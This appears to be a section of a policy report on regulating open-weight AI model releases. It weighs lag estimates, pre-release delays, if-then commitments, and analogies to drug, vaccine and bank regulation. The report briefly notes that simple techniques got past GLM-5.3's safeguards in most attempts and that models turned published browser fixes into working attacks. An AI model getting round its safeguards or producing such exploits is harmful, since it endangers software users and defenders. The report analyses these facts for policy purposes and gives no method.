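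Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 shows why a general estimate can mislead. In July, when Kimi K3 beat the best American models on a test of building web pages, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Yet UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent leading models. Officials worried about cyberattacks would have overreacted to the web page results, and the hacking tests might have misled officials worried about something else. Officials need a separate estimate of the lag for each danger.

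The measurement also comes too late to guide the decision. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, which DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched 4.3 months later. Nobody could calculate that lag until R1 came out, so in September 2024 officials would have had to guess. The post also warns that the first model to pass a threshold may have passed by luck. Evaluators usually test more closed models, so closed models have more chances to pass early, which could make the lag look longer than it is.

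AISI gives a similar warning about two closed models whose hacking ability jumped sharply in April 2026. It had estimated that open models take four to seven months to catch up, but it based that on open models that had matched earlier, weaker systems, so it couldn't predict how soon an open model would match these two.

One of those two was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than six months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open model, could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, but Barry's separate tests also put GLM-5.3 ahead of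 all other open models.

The lag could also vanish if an open-weight developer took the lead or thieves stole the weights of the best closed model. Its length may depend partly on closed models themselves. The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking accounts that collect the models' answers to train a rival.

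### Which features transfer

Agreeing on legal powers in advance matters even more for open weights than for drugs or chemicals. Congress is unlikely to debate and pass a law in 64 days. The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on a disputed reading of export rules, but the company could comply while disputing it because its models were hosted. If a developer publishes weights while a court considers whether the government can stop it, a ruling for the government will come too late to prevent that model's release.

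Published thresholds also carry over, though experience with the credit gap suggests that a single number shouldn't trigger a severe response. Crossing a threshold could instead trigger a modest step, such as an outside test and a short wait, and officials would decide whether to impose a ban. The threshold should be based on what a model can do, such as breaking into a defended network without help, rather than on how it ranks against other models.

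Temporary measures work for open weights only before publication, because officials can't undo a release. Before then, they can end a delay whenever they like. Developers already delay publication for their own reasons. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which gave evaluators up to 11 days to examine it before the weights were due. The 2014 pause on virus research lasted 38 months instead of less than a year, so a mandatory delay would need a firm end date.

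A duty to supply data works less well for foreign developers, but open weights partly make up for this because anyone can test them. Officials studying a new chemical, by contrast, often depend on the manufacturer for data. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, assessed another Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, after its release and concluded that it probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at the time. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models. Tests after release can prepare defenders and inform the next decision, but nobody can test weights that aren't public unless the developer cooperates or obeys a law requiring access.

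REACH also shows that the data have to be useful. If a registration can pass with any text in every field, a developer could meet a similar rule with a long document that reports no test of the ability officials worry about. The regulator would have to specify the tests or run them itself.

Safeguards that are always in place carry over best to open weights, because they work regardless of who published the model or when. Like a capital buffer that banks hold in normal times, they don't require officials to detect the danger first. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen. Delivering software fixes sooner after they are published leaves attackers less time to exploit them, whichever model they use. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before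 users received the updates.

These safeguards cost money every year, and some harms have no such safeguard. A faster browser update, for example, does not stop a model from writing convincing fraudulent messages. Safeguards help most where there is a physical material or a shared piece of software to protect.

### Proposals that borrow from other fields

*An FDA for AI?* (Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, 2024) asks whether governments could approve advanced AI models as they approve drugs. For developers within a government's reach, approval would solve the timing problem, because the weights would stay private until the regulator decided. But the paper concludes that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for AI, because regulators would struggle to define the product, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many actors build, modify and use a model.

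Open weights make it even harder to define what is being approved. A pharmacy sells the same drug that the regulator approved, but a user can change an open model the day after its release. An approval test would have to cover the versions that users could plausibly make, including ones without safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, which could make approval more workable later.

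In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Jessica Dai and colleagues borrow from vaccine monitoring to propose a database of reports from people harmed by an AI system. As each report arrives, analysts can repeat a statistical test for groups that suffer harm unusually often. For example, if young men receive 10% of vaccine doses but account for 40% of the reports of heart inflammation, the difference deserves investigation. In data on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to be at higher risk, using only a fraction of the original data.

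The method corrects for repeated checks, which are also why weekly vaccine monitoring needs a stricter threshold. But it requires assumptions about who reports, because a group that complains more readily can appear to be harmed more. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who uses it or how many people it affects, though a business that runs the model may know both. Airbnb, for instance, uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A reporting duty on such businesses could reveal discrimination or bad advice, but it would miss what a criminal does with a private copy.

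"If-then commitments" resemble the American rules for failing banks because both set the response before the danger appears. Under the commitments Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. Developers can therefore keep working without restrictions until a test gives a reason to impose them.

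For a hosted model, the protections in an if-then commitment might include monitoring users and blocking dangerous requests. An open-weight developer can't rely on either after publication, so the commitment may amount to a promise not to publish the weights. A voluntary commitment also binds only the companies that make it, and they can rewrite it when a competitor catches up. Bank regulators couldn't rewrite the capital rules in 2008 and followed them, but the rules relied on a lagging indicator. An if-then commitment with poorly chosen tests would have the same weakness.

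### Act before release, or wait for evidence?

The case for restricting open weights early is that releasing a dangerous model can't be undone. AISI says that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In the earlier cases, officials who waited could still stop further exposure once they were convinced, but with open weights it may be too late by then. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also says that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

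Supporters of waiting reply that restrictions take away real benefits to prevent a harm that may not occur. Mozilla points to a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and to East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. Defenders with small budgets can also afford more tests with open models, although attackers would pay the same lower prices. AISI estimated that a hacking task both models always solved would cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices, though actual costs may vary.

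A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides need to settle. Suppose publishing a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month, and a two-month delay for testing costs 2 units. There is a 5% chance that the model would cause 100 units of harm, and the tests would catch 80% of such models. The expected saving is

5% × 80% × 100 = 4 units,

so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance of serious harm is only 1%, the saving falls to 0.8 units and the delay costs more than it saves. If there is a 75% chance that another developer will soon publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the original saving falls from 4 units to 1, which also isn't enough.

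The last possibility is the main argument that restrictions merely shift use elsewhere. This argument is strongest for a model that only matches what others have already published, and weakest for the first open model with a dangerous ability. It also becomes self-fulfilling if every developer uses it to justify publishing. Mozilla says that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. With Chinese models ahead of American ones, a purely American ban would have been easy to avoid. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that AI risks cross borders, and that the success of restrictions on weights depends significantly on agreement between countries.

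China may be developing the means to restrict its own model releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using models hosted in China over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that exports of some core technology, such as the technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, would be banned. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The House committees regard the spread of Chinese open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. If they are right, Beijing has a reason to hold back a few sensitive models and keep publishing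 the rest.
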